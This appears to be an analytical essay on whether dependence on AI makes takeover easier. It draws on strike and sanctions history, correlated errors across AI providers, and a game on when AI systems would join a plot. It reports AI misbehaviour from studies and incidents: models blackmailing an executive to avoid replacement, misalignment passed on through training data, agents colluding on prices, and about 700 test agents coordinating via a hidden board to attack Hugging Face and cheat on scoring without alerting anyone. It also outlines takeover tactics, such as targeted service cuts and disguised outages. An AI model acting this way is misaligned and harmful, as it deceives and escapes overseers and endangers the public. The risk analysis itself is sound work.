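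On 27 May soldiers took over 21 petrol stations and two oil depots instead. The UWC replied that the army would now have to supply everything, including bread and milk, and that Ballylumford would close at midnight. Brian Faulkner, the head of the Executive, wanted to appoint a mediator, but the British government refused to negotiate. Faulkner resigned on 28 May, two weeks after the UWC called the strike, and the Executive collapsed.

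The strike meets all four conditions for turning reliance into power. There was no substitute for the power workers, and their threat was credible because they were already carrying it out. The authorities arrested some paramilitaries but took little action against the power workers, whom they needed. Faulkner could grant the most important demand simply by resigning.

The British government also had unusually little to lose by giving in to the demand. The Executive was less than five months old, its opponents had done very well in the general election that February, and London could take over its work the same day. So the UWC defeated a weak government, which was a much smaller feat than defeating the strong state behind it.

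The 1974 strike also had a lot of help. Melaugh puts the deep alienation of the Protestant community first among the reasons for its success, ahead of its control of key industries, and notes that most similar strikes before and after achieved little. In 1977 unionists called another strike to win tougher security and a return to majority rule, but the Ballylumford power workers voted not to join and the strike failed. This suggests that control of electricity was close to necessary, but it doesn't show that it was sufficient, since in 1974 the UWC also had the roadblocks and the support of much of the public.

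### Coal, oil and bank messages

The UWC's leaders were encouraged by British coal miners, who had just helped to force an election. Timothy Mitchell, a political theorist, argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that coal had given workers this sort of power since the late nineteenth century. Industrial countries got most of their energy from a few coalfields, through a few railway lines, docks and power stations. A fairly small number of miners, railwaymen and dockers could stop an economy by closing these, and they used this power to win the right to vote, union rights and social insurance.

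Mitchell thinks oil weakened coal workers' power. Pumps move oil through pipes, so it needs fewer workers, and they work above ground, where managers can watch them. Tankers can also change course at sea, so a strike at one port matters less. He argues that American planners encouraged Western Europe to switch to oil after 1945 partly to weaken the coal unions.

The British miners fit the first half of his argument well. In January 1972 they went on strike over pay, their first national strike since 1926. Power stations had coal in stock, but pickets stopped further deliveries of coal and other supplies, and railway workers refused to cross the picket lines. On 10 February thousands of engineering workers joined the miners outside a large coke depot in Birmingham, and the police closed its gates. By then the country was having long power cuts. An official inquiry recommended raises of around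 20%, and the miners won those raises and a few more concessions.

In November 1973 British coal miners refused to work overtime, just after Arab producers had cut supplies of oil, the obvious substitute for coal. From January the government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week. When the miners voted for a full strike, Prime Minister Edward Heath called an election on who governed Britain. His party won slightly more votes than Labour but fewer seats. Labour took office and settled with the miners within days. The miners had pressured Heath into calling the election, but it was voters who removed him, by a narrow margin.

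Governments then prepared for strikes. In 1981 Margaret Thatcher's government dropped a plan to close pits soon after the first walkouts, because coal stocks were too low for a long strike. By the time the miners struck again in 1984, power stations had large stocks of coal and could burn much more oil, and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The strikers went back to work a year later without winning any concessions.

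The rest of Mitchell's argument is harder to accept in full. Finland and Norway extended the vote early with hardly any coal mining, so narrow supply lines can't be the only explanation. Oil workers have also closed chokepoints. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers cut their country's production to a fraction of normal, which helped bring down the Shah a few weeks later. Still, the shift from coal to oil is a useful precedent for automation. When pumps replace the people at a chokepoint, power over it passes to whoever controls the pumps. If an AI system controls them, it may hold the power miners once had without having to persuade any workers.

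Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman made a similar argument about states in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). International networks for payments and data tend to grow around a few hubs, because people want to connect where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch the traffic (the "panopticon" effect) or to cut others off (the "chokepoint" effect).

Their main example of a chokepoint is SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks. In March 2012, after strong American pressure, the European Union required SWIFT to disconnect about 30 Iranian banks. Iran's oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. But a European oil embargo and American financial sanctions hit Iran at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much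 the SWIFT disconnection contributed.

Iran's banks depended on SWIFT's network, but SWIFT gained nothing from their dependence and had not wanted to expel them. The governments that could give SWIFT orders held the power. Skeptics can fairly use this as a model for AI, in which the operator of a vital service is a tool of whoever has authority over it, but the model fails if the operator stops taking orders.

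### The strike against the Kapp Putsch

German workers used the same kind of power in 1920 against people who had already seized the government. Early on 13 March, a naval brigade marched on Berlin to install Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor. The army's leaders refused to fire on the brigade, and the elected government fled. Before leaving, its Social Democratic members called for a general strike.

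In *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*, Brecht (1966), then a chancellery official, recalls putting the chancellery's official stamps in his overcoat so that Kapp could not use them. When he rang his brother for advice, his brother said he would fill the bathtub, since water was what people missed most in a strike.

The unions had exempted the waterworks and hospitals from the strike, but Berlin soon had no water, gas, electricity or trams, and most trains across the country stopped. Up to 12 million people joined. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, printers walked out when soldiers occupied two newspapers, and officials at the state bank refused to sign for the money Kapp needed. He told his representatives to take it by force, but they declined to become "official bank robbers". A volunteer corps tried to restore basic services and clashed with crowds. On 15 March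 Kapp's government decreed the death penalty for strike pickets, but it was unwilling to carry this out on a large scale, and its troops were losing faith in it. Kapp resigned on 17 March.

Brecht credits the coup's failure equally to the workers, the loyal senior officials and the shallowness of the venture. He was one of those officials, so he may overrate their part, but Kapp had prepared badly, and a better organised usurper might have lasted longer.

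This case matters to the thesis that dependence on AI makes takeover easier in a way that the Ulster strike does not. Kapp had soldiers, ministries and the title of chancellor, but he could do very little with them because he depended on people who would not work for him. In a country where AI systems ran the power stations, trains and banks, a usurper who controlled those systems would face no such strike. The automated town in the earlier comparison has lost this protection, which the staffed town has even if its crew would never try to seize power. Regular manual drills would not fully restore it, because the usurper would not need residents to run the pumps.

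### Veto and rule

| Case | No substitute | Believable threat | Protection from retaliation | Grantable demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulster power workers, 1974 | yes | yes | largely | yes, one resignation | Executive fell, London took over |
| British miners, 1972 | yes, once stocks ran low | yes | yes | yes, money | large pay rise |
| British miners, 1974 | nearly, with oil scarce | yes | yes | yes, money | pay rise, after voters replaced the government |
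| German strikers, 1920 | yes, volunteers were too few | yes | in part | yes, one resignation | Kapp fell, old government returned |
| SWIFT and Iranian banks, 2012 | nearly | yes | largely | yes, limits on a nuclear programme | a deal three years later, after many other sanctions |

Operators in these cases exercised a *veto* by stopping a policy, toppling a government or winning a concession. None of them went on to *rule*, which means getting people to carry out decisions day after day. The UWC wanted a new Assembly, but ministers from London took over instead. The German unions kept striking for several days after Kapp's fall and demanded a government led by one of their own. They helped to force out the defence minister, but the old coalition stayed in office. It then sent the army against workers in the Ruhr who had taken up arms during the strike, and more than 1,000 of them died.

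Winning a veto is easier than ruling because the other side can grant it with one decision, and people other than the strikers then do the governing. Ruling requires police, tax collectors, judges and millions of people who more or less go along.

The UWC did get some way towards ruling. It controlled the tanker drivers and roads, and it issued petrol permits from a house in a Belfast suburb. The Department of Commerce found its list of essential users "bizarre". The list included farmers but made no provision for making and moving animal feed, and it included doctors but left out the hospital staff they needed. People came to ask for permits anyway, and some in responsible positions explained to the UWC how the economy worked. Supplies improved, and one member of the government's own emergency committee thought that the UWC was "doing a good job". The department was probably biased, since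 the UWC had humiliated it, but it had little reason to exaggerate how readily people obeyed. So control over a vital supply can quickly win everyday obedience, at least from people who already half agree with those in control.

An AI system that ran fuel deliveries would not need these lessons. Where meters allow it, the system might also be able to cut off electricity to individual houses, which the UWC wanted to do but could not. Punishing only those who disobey makes a threat much more effective, because each person can escape the harm by giving in.

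### Repeated vetoes

Could an operator reach control by toppling one government after another until a compliant one took office? Suppose that it needs five successful vetoes and that each has a chance of 0.8. Its chance of winning all five is then 0.8⁵, or about one in three. If people prepare after each defeat, and the chance falls by 0.15 each time, the result is

0.8 × 0.65 × 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 0.018

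or about one in 55. The numbers are invented, but the miners' record from 1972 to 1985 looks more like the second series. The first is more likely if each victory removes one of the means of preparing, such as a stock of coal or a second power station. The miners could not stop the government from piling up coal. An AI system that managed the stocks might.

An AI operator would also lack most of what made the Ulster strike work, including the support of a community and men at roadblocks. The managers who refused to work beside soldiers in 1974 would presumably be eager to help them against a hostile AI, if such managers still existed and knew the plant. The UWC's supporters also shifted the blame for the damage. Anderson writes that by the end many Protestants held the Executive responsible. A hidden AI might also avoid blame by making its power cuts look like accidents or the result of bad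 policy, but it could not then make open demands.

Strikers also suffer from their own strikes. In the last days of the Ulster strike, failing water and sewage pumps nearly caused a crisis that would have hurt everyone, including the strikers. An AI system has no wages or family to lose, so it might hold out longer. But people would also have less reason to give in to it, because they could be less sure that it would restore services afterward. Northern Ireland's power workers lived there, so everyone could expect them to restore the power once they had won, and the return to work began the next day.

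One lasting veto might be more useful to an AI system than a series of victories. After the strike, Northern Ireland had no power-sharing government until 1999. The strike was only one of several reasons, but the memory of it affected later attempts to form one. Suppose that an AI system could defeat every attempt to replace it, and made no other demands. This would not yet be a takeover, because people would still elect governments and set taxes. But they could no longer reverse anything the system did later.

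## Whether many AI providers fail independently

An AI system can prevent its replacement only if nothing else can do its job. Several companies already sell capable AI models, and skeptics expect hospitals, banks and power grids to keep using different ones. A misaligned model would then control only part of what a takeover needs, and its users could switch to another provider, as the Pentagon did when it dropped Claude.

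If AI providers fail independently, dividing essential services among them makes it far less likely that all the services fail at once, but more likely that at least one does. Suppose that five providers each run one service, and that each provider's model has a 2% chance per year of severe misbehaviour, whatever the others do (the numbers are invented). All five services will almost never fail in the same year. But the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, almost five times the 2% chance if one provider ran everything.

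An attacker may need only some systems to fail. The Ulster power workers controlled only electricity, but without it factories stopped and sewage pumps began to fail. If a misaligned model controls the grid, a hospital needs a second system that can run the grid instead, and gains little from using a different model itself. The argument therefore depends mostly on how good the substitutes are and whether they would fail at the same time.

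### How good the substitutes are

The top AI model changes often. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one capability score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook it, and June 2026, 17 models held the top place, for a median of about seven weeks. Some of them replaced a model from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 overtook its o1-mini and GPT-5 overtook its o3-pro. Epoch also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. But when the lead is that small, anyone who needs a substitute for the top model can find one that is about as capable. In mid-2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, while the best models from Google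 and Meta scored about 155.

A customer can also use an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so its developer can't withdraw the copies. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open model was, on average, four months behind the world's best model from January to May 2026. They measured the lag for each day by finding the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag is six months if the open model must score higher outright. They warn that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

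A water company could probably tolerate even an eight-month lag, because it doesn't need the best model to run its pumps. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged that two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and other tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

Switching models takes longer than finding a capable replacement, as the Pentagon's seven months show. MIRI's essay on handing over the keys notes that switching is getting easier because AI can rebuild software and convert old data in the background. This helps customers who are merely dissatisfied, but it is less reassuring if the model they want to remove is also the one doing the conversion.

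The number of providers also means little without their market shares. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic received about 40% of companies' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. These figures combine all sectors, so they don't show whether any one sector depends on a single model. One model could run nearly all of a country's waterworks and another nearly all of its banks, and the totals could be the same as if every sector used all three. The current mix of providers also may not last, since, as MIRI's essay points out, every major AI company is trying to build a single system that is better than all others at everything.

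### Two withdrawals

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government, worried about a way around the model's safeguards, forbade access by foreign nationals with immediate effect. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users without warning. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June and the model came back the next day. Users had been without it for about 18 days.

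Users could easily switch to the company's other models, which stayed available, according to the company statement quoted in Willison (2026). One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, scores less than three points below Fable 5 on Epoch's index. But Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it. The episode is therefore poor evidence about what would happen if a hospital lost a model that had run its records for five years.

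The Fable 5 shutdown did make people look for alternatives, as Emerson's theory of power would predict. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reported that developers and businesses around the world were reassessing their dependence on American technology. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led its index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. A single order from Washington could therefore take away several of the best substitutes at once, even if none of them had misbehaved.

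OpenAI's plan to end Cursor's access to its models is a milder case. Cursor, a code editor, offers models from several companies, so a programmer who loses OpenAI's can switch to another within the editor. Skeptics should want the same arrangement for essential services, but someone has to build and test it before the first model goes wrong.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose that a power grid has five models from five providers standing by, any one of which could run it. If each has a 2% yearly chance of severe misbehaviour and they fail independently, all five fail in the same year with probability

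0.02⁵ = 0.0000000032

or 3.2 in a billion. A grid operator could safely ignore that. But the multiplication is valid only if one model's failure makes the others no more likely to fail.

Reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for shared causes, the *beta-factor model*, which they first used for nuclear power stations. They divide each unit's chance of failure, p, into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that hit every unit together, such as a flood or a design fault, and the rest comes from causes that hit one unit at a time. The chance that all n units fail is then roughly

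βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With β at 10%, the first term is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, and the second is 0.018⁵, which is about 2 in a billion. So the chance that all five models fail is about 0.2% a year, or once in 500 years, compared with once in 300 million years if their failures were independent.

| Models standing by | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 10% of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
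| 2 | 0.04% | 0.23% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 0.00000032% | 0.20% |

A second model is worth having because it makes total failure almost nine times less likely. A third, fourth or fifth adds hardly anything, because extra models don't protect against a cause of failure that they all share.

The 10% figure is an assumption. Engineers often use values between 1% and 10% for duplicated hardware, and nobody has measured one for misbehaving AI. But the chance of all five models failing independently is so small that even a rare shared cause would matter. If such a cause accounted for only about one part in six million of each model's risk, the chance of losing all five would double. The calculation is also crude, because it assumes that a shared cause always hits every unit, while a real one might hit only three of the five. A grid operator should therefore worry about which causes could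 hit all five.

People who can run the grid by hand are a different kind of backup, because most of what could make five language models fail together would not affect them. If a trained crew could take over nine times in ten after all the models had failed, the chance of losing the grid would fall from 0.2% to 0.02%. No number of extra models could reduce it that much. A crew that succeeded half the time would still help more than a sixth model.

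Automation also seems to reduce independence more than the number of providers suggests. A country with 1,000 staffed water works has 1,000 crews. If AI ran them, the country might instead rely on copies of five models, and all copies of one model share its faults. Human crews can also act together, as the strikes in Northern Ireland's power stations showed, but organising those strikes took meetings, trust and a cause the workers cared about, whereas copies of a model have the same dispositions from the start.

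### Studies of shared mistakes

Researchers can't estimate β directly, because severe misbehaviour by deployed AI systems is too rare to count. But they can measure whether models from different companies make the same mistakes on tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. The researchers also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description. For each pair of models on the leaderboards, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

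On Helm, the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would produce a match a third of the time. On the larger leaderboard, models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing, and every pair matched more often than chance.

Choosing a different company helps little. On Helm, two models from the same company matched only about two percentage points more often than two from different companies, after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy mattered much more. The study's regression implies that two models from different companies match about 60% of the time if both have average accuracy, and about 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation more accurate. This is a problem for the diversity argument, because grid operators and hospitals would want accurate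 models as substitutes.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion about capable models with a different measure, which corrects for accuracy and accounts for how confident each model is in each answer. Both teams also found that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves, which matters because companies increasingly use one model to check another's work. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, a judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct. If an operator uses a second company's model to check the first one's plans, the second model may therefore approve mistakes that both models make.

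There is no sign that newer models' mistakes are becoming more independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 newer models, and those that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, less often than the best single model (90.5%). By comparison, if 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

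Some of this agreement is less worrying than it looks. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of the models it tested got wrong. On some of them, all 37 chose the same one of nine wrong answers. Large benchmarks contain errors in their answer keys, so the models may have been right on a few of these questions. Test writers also choose tempting wrong answers, so two human students would pick the same one more often than chance as well. Random guessing is therefore too low a standard for independence. A comparison with pairs of human experts would be more informative, because the lowered-threshold thesis compares AI with the people it replaces.

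Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market, which is closer to the way a society would use many models. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of the difference is harmless, since some applicants are a worse fit for the job and any competent employer would turn them down. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects can't count on another model to avoid the same mistake.

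### Why buyers choose the same model

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used a theoretical model to explain why competing companies might end up relying on one algorithm even when this makes them worse off. In the model, two companies hire from the same pool, one after the other. Each can rank applicants with a shared algorithm or with its own staff. The algorithm is more accurate than either company's staff, but the two groups of staff make different mistakes.

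Two companies may each do better with the same hiring algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, the company that hires second works from the same ranking and repeats the first company's mistakes, while its own staff might have spotted a good applicant the first company missed. Under some conditions, the two companies together hire worse people than they would have without the algorithm, even with no breakdown or hostile act.

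The result is about hiring, but power grids and other essential services face a similar incentive. A water company that picks the second-best model for the sake of diversity makes its own service slightly worse, while the benefit goes mostly to the rest of the country, so it will probably pick the best model. Skeptics therefore can't simply expect the market to keep essential services on different models, although a regulator could require it.

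### Where shared mistakes come from

AI companies train their models on much of the same internet text, so an error that is common there can end up in all of them. Many also use *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. This is a cheap way to catch up, but it means that a substitute may have inherited the faults of the model it is supposed to replace, especially if its developer caught up by copying that model.

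Customers can't always tell which models are related. On Helm, one of Google's models and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) suggests that related models can share other traits as well as mistakes. The researchers prompted a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate long lists of numbers. They then used the numbers to train a "student" built on the same base model. The student named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned animals. A misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

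The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. This is encouraging for skeptics because it suggests that companies that train their own base models are protected from this route. Many more companies adapt somebody else's base model and sell the result under their own name, and they don't have this protection. A hospital that replaces one such product with another may still be using the same base model.

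Similar training methods can produce similar faults without any copying. If several companies reward their models for answers that human raters like, all of them may end up with models that flatter people. Market pressure can also produce similar faults. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is an essay that is mostly sceptical of the idea in its title, but it tries to make the best case for it. It imagines a world with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt models for particular customers. People still lose control, because slightly misaligned systems sell better and every company sells them. These systems don't seek power, so this is not a takeover, but the scenario shows that adding companies does little good if the same customers reward all of them for the same fault.

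Systems built by unrelated designers can also fail on the same inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of one program. The versions were very reliable, but in a million tests they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were hard for everybody. For AI systems running a power grid, a storm unlike any in the training data might be such an input. The operator's substitutes would then be no better than the original when the operator needed them.

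### Shared mistakes and shared goals

The matching rates in these studies count only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't estimate β. Two models could match on 60% of their joint mistakes and still make very few mistakes together. A wrong answer about contract law also doesn't reveal a model's goals, because the model may lack the knowledge or one of the wrong options may look plausible.

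Evidence about goals has to come from what models do when they have something to gain. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested 16 models from several companies in a fictional office, where each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek blackmailed him in 79% to 96% of runs, although some other models did so much less often. The scenario was contrived to leave few other options, and these models are now old. Still, the experiment comes much closer to testing for severe misbehaviour than a multiple-choice test does, and it suggests that the same situation can lead models from different companies to misbehave in the same way.

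Those models had similar goals but not a shared one, since each was protecting itself or its assigned task. A model that blackmails people to keep its own job has no obvious reason to help a competitor keep its job. Similar goals can even create rivalry, as when two banks both want as many customers as possible. If misaligned models want influence for themselves, they might obstruct each other unless they found it worthwhile to cooperate.

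In the correlated breakdown version of the thesis, AI systems fail together without needing a common goal. The studies of shared mistakes are a real, though indirect, reason to doubt that having many providers is much safer than having two when the risk is this kind of breakdown. A planned takeover would also require the models that run different services to act together.

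## Whether separate AI systems would act together

Skeptics think the AI systems that run a country's grid, banks and hospitals are unlikely to cooperate against people. If they did, having five providers would protect the country little better than having one, even if the providers' systems made different mistakes.

### The case against a plot

Misaligned systems from different companies would probably have different goals. Suppose one system's goal is for its bank to hold as much money as possible, and another's is for its hospital to record as few deaths as possible. Neither goal depends on the other being met, and after a takeover the two systems might fight over the same computers and electricity.

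Disloyal AI systems would also have to find each other before they could act together. A system that proposes a plot reveals that it is disloyal, and if the other system reports it, people will delete or retrain it. Human plotters reduce this risk by recruiting friends, relatives and people who share their beliefs. AI systems at different companies have no such ties, the companies can record messages between the systems, and neither system can easily hold the other to a promise about sharing power. People can also use loyal systems to watch suspect ones and send them fake invitations to a plot, so a disloyal system would have trouble telling a real invitation from a trap.

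The economist Robin Hanson sees AI takeover as another case of an old problem. Soldiers and bodyguards have always been able to turn on the people they serve, and societies have ways of keeping coups rare. He thinks AI would need special treatment only if one system could suddenly get far ahead of the rest. He expects progress to be gradual and spread over many organisations, so no system would have a decisive lead, and systems of similar ability could keep one another in check.

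The frequent changes at the top of Epoch AI's index support him on this point. But coups seldom depend on one plotter who is stronger than everyone else. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers caught up in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win. Plotters rush to the radio station because a small group can win if it convinces the rest of the army that it has already won. So if an AI takeover is like a coup, the lack of a decisive lead is only partly reassuring.

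### Rivals with a common opponent

The usual reply to skeptics is that a balance of power among AI systems protects people only if some of the systems are on people's side. If none are, and they are willing to cooperate, the outcome depends on their combined strength relative to humanity's. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has also pointed out that systems with different objectives might still coordinate against people. The bank's system and the hospital's system have different objectives, but people can switch off both, so both would gain from taking away that ability.

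Some defenders of this view compare AI systems to the colonial powers, which fought each other while conquering other peoples. In 1884 and 1885, European governments met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming African land, with no African delegates present. In 1900, eight rival powers sent troops to China to put down the Boxer uprising, and four years later two of them, Russia and Japan, were at war with each other. These governments shared no goal beyond their immediate gains and didn't need to trust each other for long.

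Rivalry sometimes saved the weaker side, though. Ethiopia bought rifles from several European countries and used them to defeat Italy in 1896. Siam lost a lot of territory to Britain and France but stayed independent, partly because both preferred to have a buffer between their colonies. People might likewise play AI systems off against each other by offering electricity, computers and legal protection to a system that cooperates. Defenders of the comparison expect this to work only for a while, because people become less useful as allies as AI systems get stronger, and a system that still wanted human support might get it more easily by lying.

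In an online discussion of this comparison, Hanson accepted that AI systems might become powerful but doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against people. People build AI systems and put each one to work for a particular owner, whereas the Europeans arrived in other people's countries as outsiders. Because of this difference, a bank's AI might side with the bank against other AI systems, just as the bank's employees side with it. But that would require training to have made the system at least somewhat loyal to the bank, and a misaligned system may lack that loyalty.

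### How sure a system would have to be

A simple game makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose that several AI systems could take over together but not alone, and that each can either join a plot or report it. A system gains G if the takeover succeeds, loses F if the attempt fails, and gets a reward R for reporting it. Let p be the chance, in its own estimate, that enough others will join. It does better by joining if

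pG − (1 − p)F > R

which is the same as

p > (F + R) / (G + F)

With G set at 100, the system needs at least this much confidence in the others:

| Loss if the plot fails (F) | No reward for reporting | Reward of 30 | Reward of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 42% | 67% |
| 100 | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 400 | 80% | 86% | 92% |

The reward matters most when the penalty is small. The penalty may often be small for an AI, because a model that its company will replace in a few months anyway has little to lose. A system that owned property might have more to lose. A reward as large as G would make joining pointless, but people may have nothing to offer that compares with control of a society, and the system would have to believe that they would actually give the reward.

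Rivalry among the plotters lowers G. If a system expects to lose half its gains to the other winners, G falls from 100 to 50. With a penalty of 100 and no reward, the system then needs 67% confidence instead of 50%. So conflicting goals make a plot harder, but they don't rule it out.

The game has two stable outcomes. No system joins a plot if each expects the others to report it, but all of them join if each expects the others to join. A war, a long blackout or one visible success could therefore change the outcome without changing the systems' goals.

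The required confidence is the same whatever share of the infrastructure a system runs, but a system with a bigger share needs fewer allies. Suppose that AI runs all essential infrastructure, and that a takeover needs systems that together run 60% of it. A system that joins can then expect the following chances of success, if each of the others decides independently:

| Division of the infrastructure | Allies needed | Others each join with 30% chance | Others each join with 70% chance |
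|---|---|---|---|
| One system runs 50%, five run 10% each | the large system needs one of five | 83% | over 99% |
| Five systems run 20% each | two of four | 35% | 92% |
| Twenty systems run 5% each | 11 of 19 | 1% | 92% |

With a penalty of 100 and no reward, a system needs to be 50% confident that the plot will succeed before it joins. If each of the others has a 30% chance of joining, only the system that runs half the infrastructure would take part. But once the small systems expect it to join, they have reason to join too, because any one of them can bring the total to the 60% the plot needs. One dominant provider could therefore start a plot that equal providers would not. Dividing the infrastructure among twenty systems gives excellent protection if each is fairly unlikely to join, but if each is likely to join, it gives no more protection than dividing it among five.

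In the game, greater dependence on AI also makes a plot more likely to succeed. Suppose that AI ran only 60% of the infrastructure, in five equal parts, and people ran the rest. A system that joined a plot would then need all four of the others to join too. If each had a 30% chance of joining, the chance of success would be 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, compared with 35% if AI ran everything. The infrastructure that matters is the part people can't take back in time, so a system that runs a service with a good fallback would add very little to a plot.

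All these figures assume that the systems decide independently, but copies of one model in the same situation will tend to reach the same decision. A copy that is inclined to join can infer that most of the others are too, so p may be close to 1 however many copies there are. If the model is loyal, this correlation helps people, because nearly all the copies will refuse.

### The attack on Hugging Face

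In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents cooperated without being asked to. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some found a way to leave each other messages, and many of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

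The attack spread much as the game would predict. About 20% of the agents active on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, and within hours over 90% were. Many agents had little to lose, because they had concluded that their task was impossible or believed that they had already disqualified themselves by cheating. One agent, which still had most of its working budget, hesitated to end its own run for an experiment that would help the others. The others urged it on, and it agreed, reasoning that its own prospects might already be close to zero.

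The agents got no reward for reporting the attack. An automated search of about 1,300 records found three to six agents that considered alerting people, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to reach anybody. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on.

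This is evidence against the view that AI systems will report each other by default. It is weaker evidence about whether they would join a plot to take over a society. Nearly all the agents had the same practical aim, which was to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could cheat on it. In an automated classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scoring, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The agents also made little effort to hide from people, so the episode barely tested whether they could keep a secret. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, which may have made them more willing to take orders from each other.

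The 1,200 were also only a small part of the agents in the test, and they had often looked for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible. The high participation rate therefore applies only to agents that had already found the board, and is not evidence of how the rest would have behaved.

### Copies and strangers

All or nearly all of the attackers were copies of two OpenAI models, about 95% of them an internal research model and about 5% GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Many of their messages were so compressed that an outsider could hardly follow them, yet other agents seemed to understand them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Models from different companies might have needed longer to understand each other, and they would have had less reason to assume that an unfamiliar agent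 thought as they did.

The agents did develop some methods that strangers could use. They agreed on ways to assign work, pause a plan and veto it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this. These methods worked unevenly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead, and another seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. Still, the agents developed these methods within about five days, so the lack of an established relationship between companies' systems may be a smaller obstacle than skeptics assume.

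Treating all copies of a model as one player is therefore safer in the game. The Hugging Face attack supports doing this, although the agent that stayed out shows that copies don't always decide alike. The attack cannot show whether models from different companies would cooperate.

Price-setting experiments suggest that AI systems working for rivals can cooperate at other people's expense without communicating. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing companies. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, though nobody told them to collude. Since the competitors all ran on the same old model, this too is mainly evidence about copies of one model. Overcharging customers is also much safer for an AI system than a revolt, because neither system has to admit that it is colluding.

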